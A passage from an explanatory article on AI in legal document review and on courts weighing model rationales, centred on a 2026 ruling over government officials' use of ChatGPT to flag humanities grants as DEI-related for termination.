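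The case summary in a prompt for aiR is close to a lawyer's private view of the dispute. If the van maker's summary calls Ruth "the engineer most likely to have noticed the problem", its lawyers have good reason to keep that from the drivers. On the other hand, the relevance criteria select documents as search terms used to, and LinkedIn handed over its search strings without much fuss, so it would be odd if a company could withhold its criteria just because they are written in sentences.

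The obvious compromise, disclosing the criteria but withholding the summary, would let the drivers argue about "suspect" without giving them the whole instruction. The model also reads the summary, and a remark there about Ruth might change its decision on her email.

In *Gormsen v. Meta*, in December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal thought it generally appropriate as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case of that complexity. This position is more cautious than the one in *Schulte*, where the model's decisions were final.

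### A yes-or-no question about 1,162 grants

In all of these cases the model's rationales stayed with the company that ran it. A model's rationales did become evidence in a dispute over grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the government chose them. In the 143-page opinion, Judge Colleen McMahon plainly disapproves of what she read.

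Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh ran the process. Both were officials at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. The grant agency's staff had already rated each grant for its connection with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and related subjects. Fox wanted reasons to end grants that the staff had marked as not applicable, so he gave the short descriptions to ChatGPT one at a time and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a short explanation.

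Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and testified that he was unsure what ChatGPT took it to mean. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications. These are some of the reasons that came back with a "Yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house, the oldest in Albany | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
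| Digitising old Boston Pops concerts | Promotes inclusion by sharing cultural heritage |
| A new pavilion for a whaling museum | Aims for an inclusive experience |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans | The event had a large effect on Black civil rights |
| A history of how plastics firms changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials, "#DEI" |

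The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to culture or history, and a model given no definition of DEI has little else to judge by. The whaling museum's description contained the word "inclusive", so that answer looks like the word matching that search researchers have found in relevance judgements. The plastics answer gives no connection with DEI and, at nearly 180 characters, is longer than ChatGPT was asked for.

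Press reports disagree about the numbers. CBS News reports that the government ended "thousands" of grants, while International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that Fox submitted "hundreds" of descriptions. According to the court's opinion, the officials' lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept. The spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers has 1,162 rows.

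The opinion also counts 1,057 grants that ended because of a DEI label. The officials combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so this isn't the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes". The rest of the 1,400 grants, at least 340, had no DEI label and ended because they dated from the previous administration.

### How the reasons came out

The government told the grantees none of this. Fox reported delivering 1,208 notices to organisations in one evening. The standard letter gave the agency's priorities and the President's agenda as grounds and didn't mention DEI, ChatGPT or anything about the particular project. A scholar who received it knew the decision had gone against her but was given no reason she could dispute.

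One person inside the agency, its acting chairman Michael McDonald, did have the reasons. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written them, but he could see that some made no sense. He wrote to Fox that there was no justification for ending a grant when the stated reason itself showed no DEI component. The officials rejected his advice and sent the notices under his name. The plain written reasons let a knowledgeable reader spot mistakes in minutes, as advocates of such reasons hope, but this made no difference because he had no power to correct them.

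When the grantees sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record. They contained no selection criteria and no trace of an AI tool. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the use of ChatGPT. ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, says in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) that the spreadsheets of ratings and of DOGE's review are now public. The grantees could use the reasons only because a judge could force the government to disclose them and was suspicious enough to do so.

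### What the reasons proved

McMahon ruled for the grantees on May 7, 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for the views it saw in them and for their association with the previous administration. She also held that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits as criteria, and that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to end the grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not order it to pay out the money.

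The finding about authority rests on emails and testimony about who was in charge, not on anything ChatGPT wrote. The written reasons mattered to the constitutional claims because they showed which features of a project had counted against it. By McMahon's account, the stated reason in hundreds of rows was simply that the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group.

ChatGPT gave opposite answers for two grants involving veterans. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese American soldiers' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project recognised Chinese American veterans. The other would have brought veterans and local people in West Texas together to read books about war. ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans".

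The government replied that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". As SDNY Blog also notes, she rejected the claim that its answers were only an "intermediary step", because the officials had never meaningfully checked whether the reasons made sense. Fox had copied the reasons word for word into the lists he used to choose grants, and the government couldn't name one case in which he had disagreed with a "Yes" and spared the grant. He also defended some of the reasons under oath. When asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

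The plaintiffs had to prove why the officials ended the grants, and the officials had adopted ChatGPT's stated reasons as their own. The court could therefore rule without proof that those reasons were faithful, meaning that they had produced ChatGPT's answer.

The government argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see if it concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the label had led to the termination whether or not it was correct, so she could decide all the grantees' claims together. The absurd reason given for ending the Dutch house grant was therefore not what made the termination unlawful. She did not decide the claims under a law against arbitrary agency decisions, which might have been the natural way to challenge absurd reasons.

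Fox's keyword list was in some ways better evidence than the rationales, because it showed directly what he was looking for. Before he turned to ChatGPT, he had searched the descriptions for words that included "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", under the heading "Detection Codes".

### What they left unknown

The reasons reveal much less about ChatGPT. The prompt told it to begin with "Yes" or "No", so the explanation came after the answer and couldn't have influenced it. McMahon writes that the reasons make clear that ChatGPT chose many labels solely because of a protected trait. This is well supported as a description of the officials' criterion once they had adopted those reasons. But it goes further than the evidence if it describes what happened inside the model, because models' explanations often leave out things that affected their answers.

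The veterans' projects have the same limitation. They differed in more than ethnicity, because one was meant to recognise people's service and the other was a reading group. Changing only "Chinese American" to "West Texas" in the first description would have been a better test. No such test appears in the opinion, and the version of ChatGPT that Fox used may no longer be available.

McMahon also wondered whether ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to end grants, and answered accordingly. That is possible, but the vague question is a simpler explanation. Asking the same question with a definition of DEI and without "at all" could help distinguish the two. If ChatGPT still answered "Yes" for the Boston Pops, her suspicion would be more plausible.

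The record doesn't give an error rate either. McMahon chose examples to support her point, as judges usually do, so they don't show how many of the 1,162 answers a careful reader would reject. Two people working from an agreed definition could label a random sample of 200 descriptions in about a day, which would be enough to estimate that number. Their labels would also show how often ChatGPT answered "No" for projects that did concern DEI, a mistake no grantee had reason to complain about.

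### What each side could contest

Each grantee at least knew about the decision from a letter. The drivers are not notified about Ruth's email, so a right to challenge individual rejections would help them little without a sample or list of rejections.

| What a party might contest | *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | *James v. Cerebras* | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single decision | Only with evidence of a specific gap in what LinkedIn produced | Only indirectly, since the main terms provide prompts and figures, not the rejected documents | Not necessary, because the court set aside all the terminations together |
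| The instruction | The 25 search strings; the plaintiffs' demands did not cover the prompt | Every prompt and every revision | The question about DEI, which became evidence of an unlawful criterion |
| The procedure | The keyword filtering, without success; nobody challenged the model's final say | The choice of model, the filtering and the kinds of document left out | Who made the decisions, on what grounds and with what authority |
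| The measured results | Only with evidence of a specific gap | Elusion in a sample of about 2,400 rejected documents, against a limit of 3% | Nothing to contest, since the record contains no error rate |
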